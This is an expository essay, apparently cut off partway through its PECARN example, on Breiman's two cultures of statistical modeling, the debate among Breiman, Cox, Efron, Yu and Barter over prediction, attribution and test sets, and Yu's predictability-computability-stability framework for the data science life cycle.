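# Bin Yu and Rebecca Barter on Breiman's "Two Cultures" as one data science process

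## Breiman's two cultures and his influence on Yu

In 2001, Leo Breiman, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished two cultures of statistics. Analysts in the data modeling culture assume that a probability model of a certain form generated their data, and they draw conclusions from its estimated parameters. Analysts in the algorithmic modeling culture treat the process that generated the data as unknown and judge an algorithm by how well it predicts new data. Breiman argued that statisticians' near-exclusive commitment to data models had led them to doubtful conclusions and kept them away from interesting problems. Bin Yu, his colleague at Berkeley, and her former student Rebecca Barter argue that both cultures belong to a single data science process. Yu's framework unifies this process through the principles of predictability, computability and stability (PCS).

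### Two ways to fill the box

In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) pictured nature as a black box that takes in input variables x and produces responses y. In a hospital, x might be a patient's age and blood test results, and y whether the patient survived. One goal of analyzing such data is prediction, which means stating the outcome for cases not used to fit the model. The other is what Breiman called "information", meaning knowledge of how nature connects the inputs to the responses.

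A data modeler fills the box with a formula. The most familiar is linear regression, which treats the response as a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise:

y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + ε

The analyst estimates the weights from the data and interprets them as a description of the mechanism. Analysts use logistic regression in a similar way for yes-or-no responses. To decide whether a particular weight matters, the analyst usually computes a p-value, which is the probability of getting an estimate at least as far from zero as the actual one if the model is right and the true weight is zero. To decide whether the model as a whole passes or fails, the analyst runs goodness-of-fit tests and inspects the residuals, the gaps between the actual responses and the fitted ones.

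Breiman complained that conclusions reached this way are about the model's mechanism, and apply to nature only if the model resembles it. He recalled a study of faculty salaries in which a statistician regressed salary on gender and 25 measures of academic performance. The coefficient for gender was significant at the 5% level, and people took this as strong evidence of discrimination, though nobody had asked whether a linear model could have produced the data. He also did not trust the usual checks to catch a bad model. When he simulated data with seven inputs and a controlled amount of curvature, standard tests did not reject a linear model until the curvature was extreme.

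An algorithmic modeler doesn't specify what is inside the box and looks for any function of x that predicts y well. The function might be a neural network, or a decision tree, which sorts cases through a sequence of yes-or-no questions. To check predictive accuracy, the analyst fits the algorithm to one part of the data, the training set, and counts its errors on another part, the test set. If there are too few cases to set aside a test set, the analyst can use cross-validation, which involves holding out a portion of the data, fitting on the rest, and measuring the error on the held-out portion, then repeating this with other portions and averaging the errors.

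Breiman came to this way of working during thirteen years as a consultant. In one project, the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to use a compound's mass spectrum to tell whether the compound contained chlorine. Breiman had data on 30,000 compounds of known structure and used 25,000 of them for training. The standard methods worked poorly on spectra of varying length, so he turned what chemists knew about how chlorine shows up in spectra into 1,500 yes-or-no questions and used them to grow a decision tree. The tree was right about 95% of the time, both on compounds with chlorine and on those without. When Breiman described the tree method to a friend in the Berkeley department, the friend first asked, "What's the model for the data?"

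Breiman estimated, without a survey, that 98% of statisticians belonged to the data modeling culture and 2% to the algorithmic modeling culture. In *Considerations Across Three Cultures*, Eloyan (2021) surmised, also without data, that the algorithmic culture had since grown beyond 2% and had split into people who build interpretable algorithms and people who build complex ones.

Breiman separated his two cultures by whether they model the inside of the box, and he gave this as his test when the statistician Emanuel Parzen objected that there were many cultures. The division is not between prediction and inference, which means drawing conclusions about unknown quantities with a measure of uncertainty. Breiman wanted both prediction and information from whatever went into the box.

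The two cultures can also use the same technique. Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, another discussant of Breiman's paper, described a logistic regression with 162 weights, only one of which had a p-value below 5%. By textbook standards it was a poor model, but Hoadley kept it because it predicted well. On the test sample it slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. He was using a data modeler's tool as an algorithmic modeler would. *Bridging Breiman's Brook* (2021) makes a related complaint about Breiman's terms, that he repeatedly conflates data models in general with parametric models, which fix the formula in advance and leave only a few numbers to estimate. One can assume that noise surrounds some true function without assuming that the function is a straight line.

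### Why accuracy should bring information

Breiman's case for accuracy starts from comparing the outputs of the two boxes, nature's and the model's, when both receive the same x. The closer the outputs, the better the model emulates nature, and the more reason there is to trust what it shows about the variables. If a model predicts badly, there is little reason to think it describes the mechanism.

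His favorite predictor was the random forest, which he had developed. It grows many decision trees and combines their predictions by vote. Each tree gets its own bootstrap sample, a data set of the same size as the original, drawn from it at random with replacement. At each split the method considers only a random selection of the variables, which makes the trees differ more. On a letter-recognition data set, the forest cut the test error of a single tree from 12.4% to 3.4%, but on a diabetes data set it cut the error only from 25.3% to 24.2%.

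Breiman gave random forests an F for interpretability, because nobody can read a hundred trees the way one reads a regression equation. He denied that this was a decisive objection to using them, writing, "The goal is not interpretability, but accurate information." His main example was a data set of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died, with 19 variables for each patient.

| Method | Error rate |
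|---|---|
| Calling every patient a survivor | 20.6% |
| Logistic regression, all variables | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression, variables 7 and 11 only | 22.9% |
| Logistic regression, variable 12 only | 15.7% |
| Random forest, all variables | 12.3% |
| Random forest, variable 12 or variable 17 only | 14.3% |

Variables 7 and 11 looked most important in the logistic regression because they had the largest weights, but a regression on those two alone did worse than predicting that every patient would survive. To measure a variable's importance in the forest, Breiman shuffled its values among the held-out patients and recorded how much the error rose. Variables 12 and 17 stood out by this measure. They were highly correlated, and either one alone predicted nearly as well as the complete set.

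This is good evidence that the regression's weights were a poor guide to what predicted death, but weaker evidence that forests predict better than regressions in general. The gap between 17.4% and 12.3% is about eight patients in 155, and repeating the random split a hundred times, as Breiman did, adds no new patients. The logistic regression also improved when it used only variable 12, which suggests that the other eighteen variables caused part of its error.

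### The Rashomon effect

Many different models may predict about equally well on the same data. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same incident. Correlated variables can produce it. Suppose that floor area and number of rooms rise together across a sample of houses. One equation predicts price from area and another from rooms, with nearly the same error. A reader of the first would conclude that buyers pay for space, and a reader of the second that they pay for rooms.

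Thirty variables allow about 140,000 different five-variable regressions, and Breiman noted that many of them generally come within 1% of the lowest error. He wrote out three such equations as an illustration. Only one variable appears in more than one of them, and its weight is −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another. He found a similar effect in trees and neural networks. When he removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a quite different tree with almost the same test error, and 100 runs of a small neural network from different starting weights gave him 32 distinct solutions of about equal accuracy. He called this sensitivity to small changes instability.

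The effect is a problem for the data modeler who presents one well-fitting equation as nature's mechanism, and for Breiman too. If several equally accurate models disagree about which variables matter, we can't use accuracy to choose among them. High accuracy is then better treated as a condition for taking a model seriously than as proof that its account is true. Breiman's remedy was to combine many competing models, as a forest does, instead of selecting one. In the hepatitis data, the forest identified both of the correlated variables, where a search for the single best equation might have kept just one or the other.

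*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) draws a further consequence from the Rashomon effect that Breiman missed. He believed that accuracy and simplicity generally conflict, but when many models predict about equally well, some of them may be simple, which removes much of the reason to expect a conflict.

### Cox, Efron and the rejoinder

*Statistical Science* printed Breiman's paper with comments and a reply. The commenter who disagreed most was David Cox of Oxford, whose own model for survival times was among the standard tools Breiman criticized. Cox found Breiman's picture of mainstream statistics thought-provoking but partly a caricature. He would start from a question or a scientific hypothesis, whereas Breiman seemed to start from data. He accepted, somewhat reluctantly, that a purely empirical black box can be the better choice for something like real-time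 flood forecasting, where the future resembles the data. But people often need predictions for quite different conditions, such as how the annual number of cancers in the United States would change if doctors cut their use of X-rays by 10%. Cox thought such predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. He also suspected that weak data and poor study design limit conclusions more often than ineffective analysis does.

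In his rejoinder Breiman conceded much of this. He agreed about predictions under changed conditions and about the usefulness of a simple data model where the science is well understood or the data are scarce. He denied ever working on a project that began with data and no objective. But he would not accept that every problem should start with a formal model. In genetics, analysts now had thousands of variables and few samples, and nobody could write down a credible model in advance. He answered the charge of caricature by saying that most people who analyze data do so with standard software packages, and that these people, rather than careful modelers like Cox, are the mainstream by head count.

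The concession matters more than Breiman acknowledged. A test set drawn at random from the same data measures how well an algorithm predicts more cases of the same kind. It cannot show what would happen after an intervention that nobody has made yet. Hoadley, who broadly agreed with Breiman, also warned that a good score on today's test sample does not guarantee a good score on future ones, because populations change. Breiman answered that one could gather data in the new setting and refit, which works only when such data exist.

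Bradley Efron of Stanford, the inventor of the bootstrap, was friendlier to the new algorithms but thought that Breiman overstated the role of prediction. He argued that accurate prediction is enough for the post office, which only needs to read handwritten addresses correctly, but that most statistical surveys ultimately aim to identify causes. Efron also distrusted contests between methods, since a researcher can easily favor the new one by choosing convenient examples or tuning the old one less carefully. Breiman replied that if a model barely improves on a trivial guess, the causal factors identified with it deserve little trust, and that the more accurate a model is, the more one can trust the variables it identifies as important.

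Breiman and Efron came closest to agreement over the hepatitis data, which Efron had analyzed earlier with bootstrap samples. Breiman thought Efron had missed variables 12 and 17 because each stood in for the other. Efron replied that one or the other had appeared important in 60% of the samples, while variable 19 alone had appeared important in 59%. He asked in what sense any of them was "important". Breiman admitted that the question had puzzled him on and off for quite a while, and that importance did not yet have a satisfactory theoretical definition.

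Even Richard Olshen, who had written the standard book on decision trees with Breiman and two others, only partly agreed with him. In *Remembering Leo Breiman*, Olshen sided with Cox on beginning from a question, but thought Breiman's critique was "right on" for survival analysis, because predicting how long the next patient will live matters far more than testing hypotheses about past patients.

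### Yu and Breiman at Berkeley

Yu heard Breiman's views in conversation before he published them. In *Remembering Leo*, Yu (2010) recalls that after she joined the Berkeley faculty in 1993, their offices were on the same floor, and he would tell her in the hallway what was on his mind. In one of these talks he asked her to join a journal club on neural networks. He also "dragged" her to Denver for the 1996 meeting of NIPS, the main yearly conference of neural network researchers. By her account, these exchanges first led her toward work in machine learning, the field outside statistics where algorithmic modeling had developed.

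Yu also first heard of AdaBoost from Breiman. This algorithm builds a strong classifier out of many weak ones, adding them one at a time and giving more weight to the cases that earlier ones got wrong. Adding so many classifiers should cause overfitting, in which a model fits the noise in its training data and predicts new cases worse. AdaBoost was surprisingly resistant to overfitting, which puzzled Breiman. He later showed that the algorithm can be derived as gradient descent, a step-by-step reduction of a measure of error, and this opened related methods to mathematical study.

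Yu took up the puzzle with Peter Bühlmann, a Swiss statistician who had attended a machine learning reading group of Breiman's at Berkeley. Bühlmann and Yu (2002), in *Boosting with the L2-Loss*, studied a simpler variant, L2Boost. It fits a weak method to the data, computes the residuals, fits the same method to the residuals, adds the result to the first fit, and repeats. Suppose that the weak method captures a share λ of some component of the responses. After m repeats, the boosted fit captures

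1 − (1 − λ)ᵐ⁺¹

of it. With λ at one half, the share goes from 1/2 to 3/4 to 7/8, so each round adds half as much as the one before. The systematic error shrinks exponentially fast. The error from fitting noise does rise, but by ever smaller amounts, and it never exceeds the variance of the noise itself. In ordinary linear regression, by contrast, each added variable increases the model's complexity by a constant amount.

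Boosting can still overfit. If L2Boost runs forever, it reproduces the training data exactly, including the noise, so the analyst has to stop it early, using a test set or cross-validation to decide when. The proof also covers only squared error and a restricted class of weak methods. It doesn't cover AdaBoost itself, so Bühlmann and Yu (2009), in *Boosting*, call it a partial explanation of AdaBoost's resistance to overfitting.

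The proof also combines Breiman's two cultures. It concerns an algorithm that he would have placed in the algorithmic modeling culture, but it begins by assuming that the responses equal an unknown function plus random noise. Breiman had found assumptions of that general kind at the start of nearly every article in the statistics journals. Here the assumption is used to explain why an algorithm predicts well, and it does not specify the function's form. *Bridging Breiman's Brook* credits the progress of recent decades to such merging of the cultures, not to the abandonment of data modeling.

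Yu has given slightly different accounts of how she came to the field. In Behr (2023), *Interview, Building trust in medical AI algorithms with veridical data science*, she says she entered it during a stay at Bell Labs in the late 1990s, when she joined Bühlmann in analyzing bagging, Breiman's method of averaging a predictor over many bootstrap samples. She adds that Breiman "further encouraged" her after she returned to Berkeley in 2000. The two accounts are compatible, since Bühlmann (2010), in *Remembrance of Leo Breiman*, traces his own interest in bagging and boosting to Breiman's excitement about them.

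By 2010, Yu had made Breiman's 2001 paper "a must-read" in her graduate course in applied statistics. Yu and Barter (2020) wrote *The Data Science Process* in response to a new essay by Efron on prediction and traditional regression. They said that Yu's work in machine learning started with Breiman's paper and her talks with him, but they were now looking for connections between his two cultures.

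## The 2020 argument with Efron for one culture

Efron won the International Prize in Statistics in 2019 and turned his prize lecture into a paper for the June 2020 issue of the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*. The journal printed it with comments, including a three-page reply by Yu and Barter subtitled "One Culture". In December the *International Statistical Review* reprinted the paper and its discussion in an issue honoring Efron, which Statistics Views describes in *International Statistical Review Special Issue*. The reply answers Efron and is not part of the 2021 special issue of *Observational Studies* on Breiman's paper, where people sometimes place it.

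### Three tasks and six contrasts

In *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, Efron (2020) divides regression into three tasks. Prediction means predicting the response for new cases. Estimation means using noisy observations to recover the "surface", the function that gives the average response for each combination of inputs. Attribution means assigning significance to individual predictors.

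A traditional regression can do all three at once. Efron's example was a set of 812 very sick newborns at an African hospital, 207 of whom died. He fitted a logistic regression to eleven measurements taken on admission. The weights described the surface, the p-values marked six of the eleven measurements as significant, and the fitted probabilities gave the wrong outcome for 18% of the babies. A random forest did about as well, with 17% errors. Efron calls forests, boosting, neural networks and similar methods "pure prediction algorithms", because they go directly for accuracy and neglect the other two tasks. He drew six contrasts between them and traditional regression:

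| | Traditional regression | Pure prediction algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A smooth surface plus noise | Direct prediction, possibly jagged |
| 2 | Long-term scientific truth | Accuracy, possibly short-term |
| 3 | Parametric models, with causes in mind | Nonparametric black boxes |
| 4 | Researchers choose a few predictors | The algorithm chooses among many |
| 5 | Many more cases than predictors, from a narrowly defined population | Often more predictors than cases, from mixed sources |
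| 6 | A theory of optimal inference | Training and test sets |

Efron offered the six rows as a description of current practice and expected exceptions to each. Smoothness, in the first row, means that a small change in an input produces a small change in the response. When he fitted a random forest to data on 164 doctors taking a cholesterol drug, the predicted benefit jumped up and down as the dose increased, which is implausible for a drug.

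Efron's main example was a prostate cancer study of 52 patients and 50 healthy men, with measurements of 6,033 genes for each man. He trained a forest on a random half of the men, and it misclassified only one of the other 51. In a hundred repetitions with new random splits, the most common number of errors was two. He found this disconcerting because statisticians have struggled to find significant genes in such studies. He suspected that prediction is easier than estimation or attribution, and he gave two calculations in support.

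In the first, a statistician has 25 draws from a normal distribution with variance 1 and wants to estimate its center. The average has an expected squared error of 1/25, or 0.04. The median's is about 0.063, or 57% more. If the task is instead to predict one new draw, the variance of that draw adds 1 to both errors, making them 1.04 and 1.063. The median is now only 2% worse, so a method that wastes information can still predict well.

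The second calculation compares prediction with attribution. Suppose that N₁ genes differ between the sick and the healthy, all by the same amount, and that N₀ genes do not differ. A weighted sum of all the genes can classify a new person, and the square of its signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to

N₁² / N₀

Accurate prediction is then possible as long as the number of relevant genes, N₁, grows as fast as the square root of the number of irrelevant genes, N₀. Attribution, which means identifying the relevant genes individually, requires N₁ to grow in proportion to N₀. If the irrelevant genes increase a hundredfold, prediction requires ten times as many relevant genes and attribution requires a hundred times as many. Prediction requires fewer because it can pool many weak signals, while attribution has to pick out each gene separately.

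### Choosing a test set

Efron then repeated the prostate analysis, this time training on the patients and controls with the lowest identification numbers and testing on those with the highest. The forest's errors rose from one to 12 out of 51, and boosting's rose from two to 14. He guessed that the researchers had enrolled the men in numerical order and that their methods had changed slightly along the way. Such a trend appeared among the healthy men but not among the patients, so his explanation remains unconfirmed.

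Efron also built an artificial case in which the cause was certain. Four hundred subjects arrive one per day, alternating between treatment and control, and each of 200 genes responds to treatment only during occasional 30-day episodes. The forest's error rate was only 19% on a random test set, because most test days fell close to training days. It was about 45%, little better than guessing, when he tested on the last 80 days. Efron said he would worry about recommending the prostate rule to a friend.

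Yu and Barter agreed that randomly splitting data into training and test sets can give a far too optimistic estimate of accuracy. Efron used such examples to show that predicting between known cases is easier than predicting beyond them, whereas Yu and Barter thought the analyst had chosen the wrong test set. A random split gives the two sets the same distribution but does not make them independent, and future data often come from another source or from other circumstances. Yu and Barter therefore thought the test set should represent the data on which people will use the algorithm, whether or not the split is random.

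He and Wang (2021) describe a case in *Comments on "Two Cultures"* that supports Yu and Barter. A neural network had outperformed radiologists at detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, but a later study found that it relied partly on features specific to each hospital, because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. Testing the network on X-rays from new hospitals could expose this problem, which a random split of the same X-rays would not.

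Efron disagrees little with Yu and Barter on this in practice. He suggested testing a rule for the brightness of supernovas on the most distant ones available, since astronomers want to apply it to supernovas even farther away. He also credited Yu and her coauthor Karl Kumbier with a useful distinction between internal and external testing. But Yu and Barter's principle requires the analyst to know how future data will differ from present data, and even Efron could only guess at this in the prostate study.

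### Shared tools and the "truth" of a regression

Yu and Barter's evidence against two cultures comes largely from practice. They wrote that people who use pure prediction algorithms routinely combine them with logistic regression and with principal component analysis, a classical method that condenses many correlated variables into a few. Many machine learning textbooks teach linear regression and maximum likelihood, the standard way to choose a model's parameters. Yu and Barter had also used both kinds of method on problems with few variables and with many, contrary to Efron's fifth contrast.

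This is testimony from one research group, but other evidence supports it. In the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, He and Wang found the phrase "prediction error" in 16 articles from 1998 to 2000 and in 86 from 2018 to 2020. Articles with the phrase "logistic regression" rose only from 79 to 138. Colleagues of He and Wang in concussion research ask them about both predictive accuracy and significance tests.

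However, people can use the same tools for different aims. Hoadley's credit-scoring regression only had to predict well, but an epidemiologist who runs a logistic regression would be badly misled by a variable that predicts the outcome only because it stands in for something else. Baiocchi and Rodu (2021), in *Reasoning Using Data*, accordingly replace the two cultures with three types of reasoning. Warranted reasoning relies on randomized trials and sampling, and model reasoning on models such as linear regression. Outcome reasoning is the newest, and they think it is what Breiman was really describing. Yu and Barter's examples weaken Efron's contrasts about technique and data size, but weaken his contrast about purpose much less. Their best reply would be that one project often has several purposes, as the concussion research does.

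Yu and Barter also disputed the contrast about purpose by arguing that the "truth" a traditional regression supposedly represents "is rarely justified or validated". Its formula rarely comes from verifiable knowledge of the subject, and people often defend it by citing its predictive accuracy, which Efron had listed under prediction algorithms instead. Like Breiman, Yu and Barter thought that a regression that predicts badly is unlikely to have captured any truth. And since a regression's conclusions should hold for new data, it needs a test set as much as a random forest does.

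Another way to check a regression is to refit it to new data and compare the weights. Efron refitted his newborn regression to 246 babies from a second year. The correlation between the old and new weights was 0.79, but the weight of the Apgar score, a rating of a newborn's condition, shrank from −0.58 to −0.27. The first year's rule misclassified 22% of the second year's babies, compared with a cross-validated error rate of 20% on the first year's. The error rate gave almost no sign that a weight had roughly halved, though with so few babies, chance may explain much of that change.

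Efron's idea of truth was also more modest than the reply implies. He conceded that a regression might not yield eternal truth, but asked for "at least some takeaway message transcending current experience". Yu and Barter similarly want conclusions that generalize to new data.

### Attribution and iterative random forests

The two sides disagreed most about whether an accurate algorithm can also show which variables matter. A forest gives each variable an importance score, which in the version Efron used adds up how much the splits on that variable help to separate the classes. In the prostate data, the first forest predicted almost perfectly, and 348 of the 6,033 genes had positive scores. Efron deleted the top gene and refitted the forest, which now made no errors on the test set. He then deleted all 348, and the new forest again made none. It relied on 364 other genes, and when he deleted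 those as well, the next forest made one error. Efron concluded that a high score here did not work as a significance test.

Yu and Barter answered that their group had seen "great success" with importance scores. Their example was the iterative random forest, which Sumanta Basu, Karl Kumbier, James B. Brown and Yu introduced in 2018. It looks for interactions, in which variables affect the outcome jointly. For example, a gene might switch on only where two particular proteins both attach to the DNA. The method has four steps:

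1. Fit an ordinary random forest and compute the importance of each variable.
2. Fit a new forest in which the random choice of variables at each split favors those with high scores. Repeat this several times, so that the trees concentrate on the more useful variables.
3. Trace the decision paths of the last forest, meaning the series of splits that leads from the top of a tree to a final group of cases. Search for sets of variables that often occur together on the paths to the outcome of interest.
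4. Repeat the procedure on many bootstrap samples, and record how often each set turns up.

Basu and colleagues applied this method to fruit fly embryos to predict which stretches of DNA act as enhancers (sequences that increase gene activity) early in development. Their predictors included measurements of where regulatory proteins attach to the DNA. Twenty pairs of these proteins appeared in more than half of the bootstrap samples, and earlier research had reported physical interactions for 80% of the pairs. The method also found sets of three, which the researchers proposed as candidates for follow-up experiments.

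This is better evidence than a high importance score, because it compares the algorithm's findings with results other scientists obtained by other methods. How much better depends on how many pairs picked at random would also have a reported interaction, and some would, because biologists have studied these proteins closely. The fly data were also an easier case than Efron's prostate data. Basu and colleagues had thousands of stretches of DNA and only dozens of predictors, most of them measured because biologists already thought they mattered, while Efron had 102 men and 6,033 genes. The fly result shows that prediction and attribution can go together, as Yu and Barter claimed, but it doesn't answer Efron's objection about data with many weak and interchangeable predictors.

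In Efron's prostate data, the lasso predicted poorly but still found genes that he considered useful leads. The lasso is a form of regression that sets most weights to exactly zero and keeps a few strong predictors. It made 13 errors on the test set, while the random forest made one. But when Efron applied the lasso to all 102 men, the 29 genes it ranked highest differed strongly between patients and controls. The ranking and the differences come from the same men, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the genes are related to cancer. Still, an analyst who chose a method by its test error would have discarded this list.

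In *Bridging Breiman's Brook*, Lucas Mentch and Giles Hooker raise more basic doubts about importance scores. They recommend against the shuffling score that Breiman used on the hepatitis data. Shuffling one variable creates combinations that never occur, such as very warm December days, and the score tends to exaggerate the importance of correlated variables. Efron's importance score favors variables that offer more places to split. Mentch and Hooker prefer to shuffle the variable in the training data, rebuild the forest and see whether the predictions change.

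Even a test of importance can mislead. Adding pure noise variables sometimes makes a random forest more accurate, and the test then correctly shows that the noise helps. A variable can therefore help an algorithm without being connected to the outcome in the real world. The iterative random forest starts from importance scores, so a bias in them could affect its results. Repeating the analysis on bootstrap samples guards against accidents of one sample, but not against a bias that recurs in all of them.

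### Approximation and "truthful" data science

Yu and Barter also objected to estimation as Efron described it, because it assumes an underlying truth that a model can uncover. They had come to believe that neither kind of method can attain such a truth. They aim for approximations that are accurate in a particular domain, by a particular measure of performance. Yet they call their framework "veridical" data science and translate the word as "truthful".

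One can reconcile the two by applying "truthful" to the analyst, who can report honestly on a model that is only approximate. Yu and Barter ask analysts to document their judgment calls, the choices a competent colleague could reasonably have made differently, and they describe the goal as reliable, reproducible and transparent work.

Yu and Barter's modest aim is harder to reconcile with their own best example. They say iterative random forests helped verify known gene interactions and identify new ones. Two proteins either interact in a fly embryo or they don't, and a biologist who runs the follow-up experiment wants to know which. Accuracy by some performance measure is enough for a claim about predictions, but not for a claim that two proteins interact. If prediction and attribution go together, at least some of the results are meant to be true, even if the model that suggested them is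 not. Yu and Barter would have done better to say that particular conclusions drawn from a model can be true even though the whole model never is.

### Efron's rejoinder and the role of theory

Efron ended his paper hoping for a reunification, which he thought had barely begun because the theory was missing. Maximum likelihood theory sets a limit on how accurate an estimate can be. Nothing comparable exists for prediction, so when several algorithms finish close together in a contest, nobody knows whether another could do much better. Yu and Barter thought reunification was much further along. They considered theory important but less critical than empirical evidence, and thought theory should follow from that evidence.

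Efron (2020) conceded in his rejoinder that the cultures had more "connective tissue" than he had credited, and that Yu and Barter had given convincing examples. He was also convinced by the examples in *Discussion of "Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution" by Bradley Efron*, where Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2020) saw "more of a continuum" between old and new methods. Efron observed that both groups were insiders who had developed modern prediction methods, and that insiders were the happiest with the fit. He still believed in the disconnect, and judged that five of his six contrasts had survived the discussion more or less unharmed. The exception was the second, about truth and accuracy, which he acknowledged Yu and Barter had vigorously resisted.

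The following year, *Observational Studies* marked the twentieth anniversary of Breiman's paper with its special issue. Several contributors agreed that the divide had narrowed, and Mentch and Hooker mostly credited the statistical analysis of algorithms, the kind of work Efron had asked for. Their main example is the random forest. If each tree gets a random subsample of the data instead of a bootstrap sample, the forest's prediction is a type of average that statisticians had long known how to analyze. Under suitable conditions its random error follows a normal distribution, so statisticians can compute a confidence interval for a prediction and test whether a variable affects it. The interval is for what such forests would predict on average, though, and showing that this is close to the true average response requires further assumptions.

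They used such a test on 25,727 birdwatching records from six wildlife refuges in the northeastern United States, to find out whether daily temperature affects when tree swallows migrate in the fall. Temperature depends so closely on the date that it adds little to the predictions of a forest given both. The researchers therefore replaced each temperature with its difference from the average for that date and place. They compared forests built on the real differences with forests built on shuffled ones, and found strong evidence of an effect at four of the six refuges. They didn't have to write down a formula for migration, but their result depended on a formal test and on defining the variable as carefully as a data modeler would.

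This supports Yu and Barter's view that the methods can work together, and Efron's view that they needed theory. But according to Mentch and Hooker, the theory of boosting remained rudimentary, and statisticians had done strikingly little on deep learning, which had produced the largest gains in accuracy of the previous decade. They also found that computer scientists still cared mostly about the "what", and statisticians about the "how" and "why". Unlike Yu and Barter, they thought the two fields could make progress without uniting, as long as neither dismissed the other's way of thinking.

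## One process from question to report

### Before and after the box

Breiman's two cultures disagree about how to model data. Before an analyst fits a model, people have chosen a question and collected and cleaned the data, and afterwards someone has to explain the result to those who will act on it. McCormick (2021), in *The "given data" paradigm undermines both cultures*, objected that both sides treat the data as fixed, which leaves a more complicated method as the main way to learn more.

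Tyler McCormick works in global health, estimating causes of death in places where most people die outside hospitals and nobody formally records why. An analyst there can use a complex model to extrapolate far beyond the few available records, or wait for complete ones. McCormick wants statisticians to help decide which new data to collect with limited money, and to tell policymakers how good the estimates are.

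He also describes projects that use both cultures in turn. For example, researchers interview a relative of someone who has died, an algorithm predicts the cause of death from the answers, and a regression relates the predicted causes to age or region. The regression's uncertainty estimates have to account for the algorithm's errors. *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (2025) connects this practice to Yu's framework and cautions that correcting for prediction errors covers only part of stability, because study design and data collection matter too.

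Yu also looks beyond the box, to the data science life cycle, from forming the question to reporting the results. In their 2024 textbook, *Veridical Data Science*, Yu and Barter credit the view of analysis as a process of many stages to George Box in 1976 and to Cox and Snell in 1981. Cox later told Breiman to start from a question. McCormick mostly asks statisticians to take on neglected work, while Yu wants them to apply the same three principles at every stage.

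### What each principle adds

Yu and Kumbier set out the principles in *Veridical Data Science* (2019), a paper with the same title as the textbook. Rewolinski and Yu's *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI* (2025) gives an updated version for practitioners.

Predictability is a reality check in which the analyst shows that a result reappears in relevant new data and agrees with what experts know. The principle comes from the algorithmic modeling culture and its use of test sets. For example, if an analyst finds risk factors for hospital readmission among American patients, the analyst should show that they also predict readmission in Europe before European hospitals use them. Some analyses, such as grouping patients by symptoms, have no outcome to predict. The analyst can then check whether similar groups appear in held-out data, or ask a doctor whether the groups make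 sense. The doctor's opinion is a weaker check than a test set, because people can find plausible explanations for many accidental patterns.

Computability means that the analysis is feasible with the available time, memory and computing power. Rewolinski and Yu also trace this principle to machine learning. These resources limit how many alternative analyses anyone can check, since ten decisions with two options each already allow 1,024. Computability also covers simulations modeled on the real data, in which the analyst generates artificial data with a known right answer and checks whether the method finds it. To do this, the analyst has to assume a process that generates the data, as a data modeler would. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, extend computability to human time and effort, since experts cannot review every output of a large AI system.

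Stability means that a conclusion survives reasonable perturbations, such as a different way of cleaning the data. It draws on the data modeling culture's concern with sampling uncertainty, which is how much an estimate would change with a different sample. Yu and Barter describe stability as an expansion of Efron's bootstrap, which measures this uncertainty. The expansion covers every judgment call, including the choice of algorithm and even the type of graph. Breiman had also worried about unstable trees and neural networks, so the principle comes from both cultures.

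An analyst first uses predictability to discard analyses that fail against reality, then looks at how much the remaining ones disagree. Rewolinski and Yu call this common sense and compare it to combining good doctors' opinions about a serious illness. But someone has to decide which perturbations are reasonable. An analyst who tries only a few similar options will find almost any result stable, while including bad options can make a sound result look fragile.

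Rewolinski and Yu say that PCS integrates "the two cultures of machine learning and statistics" and cite Breiman for the phrase. Breiman, however, divided ways of modeling data, and he was a statistician on the algorithmic side. The two academic fields are easier to unify than Breiman's cultures, because they can share a checklist even if their members still disagree about whether to assume a model.

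### Six stages and a record of choices

Rewolinski and Yu divide the life cycle into six stages. The table gives one choice and one check for each. The check on wording comes from Yu and Barter's reply to Efron.

| Stage | A choice | A check |
|---|---|---|
| Problem formulation and data collection | How to word the question | Confirm that everyone on the team gives each word the same meaning |
| Data cleaning and exploration | Whether to drop or fill in missing values | Repeat the later analysis on several cleaned versions |
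| Finding structure without outcome labels (optional) | How many groups to look for | See whether random subsamples produce the same groups |
| Predictive modeling | Which algorithms and settings to use | Test on held-out data, then refit to slightly altered data |
| Evaluation of results | Which measures and graphs to use | Show experts fake results alongside the real ones |
| Communication | Whether to release a paper, software or both | Publish the code so that others can examine the choices |

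Analysts often move back and forth between stages. A histogram may show that many values are missing, and a different graph of the same variable may show impossible ones, so the analyst returns to cleaning. In the modeling stage, Rewolinski and Yu want analysts to choose a measure of stability in advance, as they do for accuracy. They also prefer to keep several models that predict well, consistent with the Rashomon effect, unless the users need a single simple rule.

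The fake results guard against confirmation bias. Yu's group did something similar in a study of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease that thickens the heart muscle. They used a version of the iterative random forest to propose genes and pairs of genes that might affect the disease. The researchers then mixed the highly ranked proposals with middle-ranked and random ones, and biologists reviewed them without knowing which the method had ranked highly.

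The analyst records all this in PCS documentation, which includes each judgment call and the reason for it, along with the relevant subject knowledge, code and graphs. Some fields deal with the same problem through preregistration, in which researchers commit to an analysis before they see the data. Rewolinski and Yu object that this can keep researchers from following up unexpected findings. They would let analysts explore freely and then require strong evidence, including stability across different ways of cleaning the data. But preregistration leaves a dated plan that outsiders can compare with the final report, whereas an analyst who writes PCS documentation afterwards could leave out perturbations that gave unwelcome results.

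### Nineteen versions of one dataset

Rewolinski and Yu's running example is a study by the Pediatric Emergency Care Applied Research Network (PECARN) of children with head injuries. CT scans can show dangerous brain injuries, but only about 5% of them show any injury, and by one estimate, one in 313 head scans of children causes a cancer. The PECARN team wanted to identify children who could safely go without a scan. Staff at 25 emergency departments filled in a standard form for each child, and the team published the data, the forms and a short decision rule. They did not publish their cleaning or modeling code, so outsiders can't easily judge the choices they made in those stages.

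The raw data contain 125 variables for over 43,000 children. Many entries are missing, some deliberately. For example, if a child had no injury above the collarbones, staff entered the code 92 ("not applicable") in six fields about the injury's location. Other fields are blank by mistake. Some entries contradict each other, as when a child's total score on the Glasgow Coma Scale differs from the sum of its three parts.

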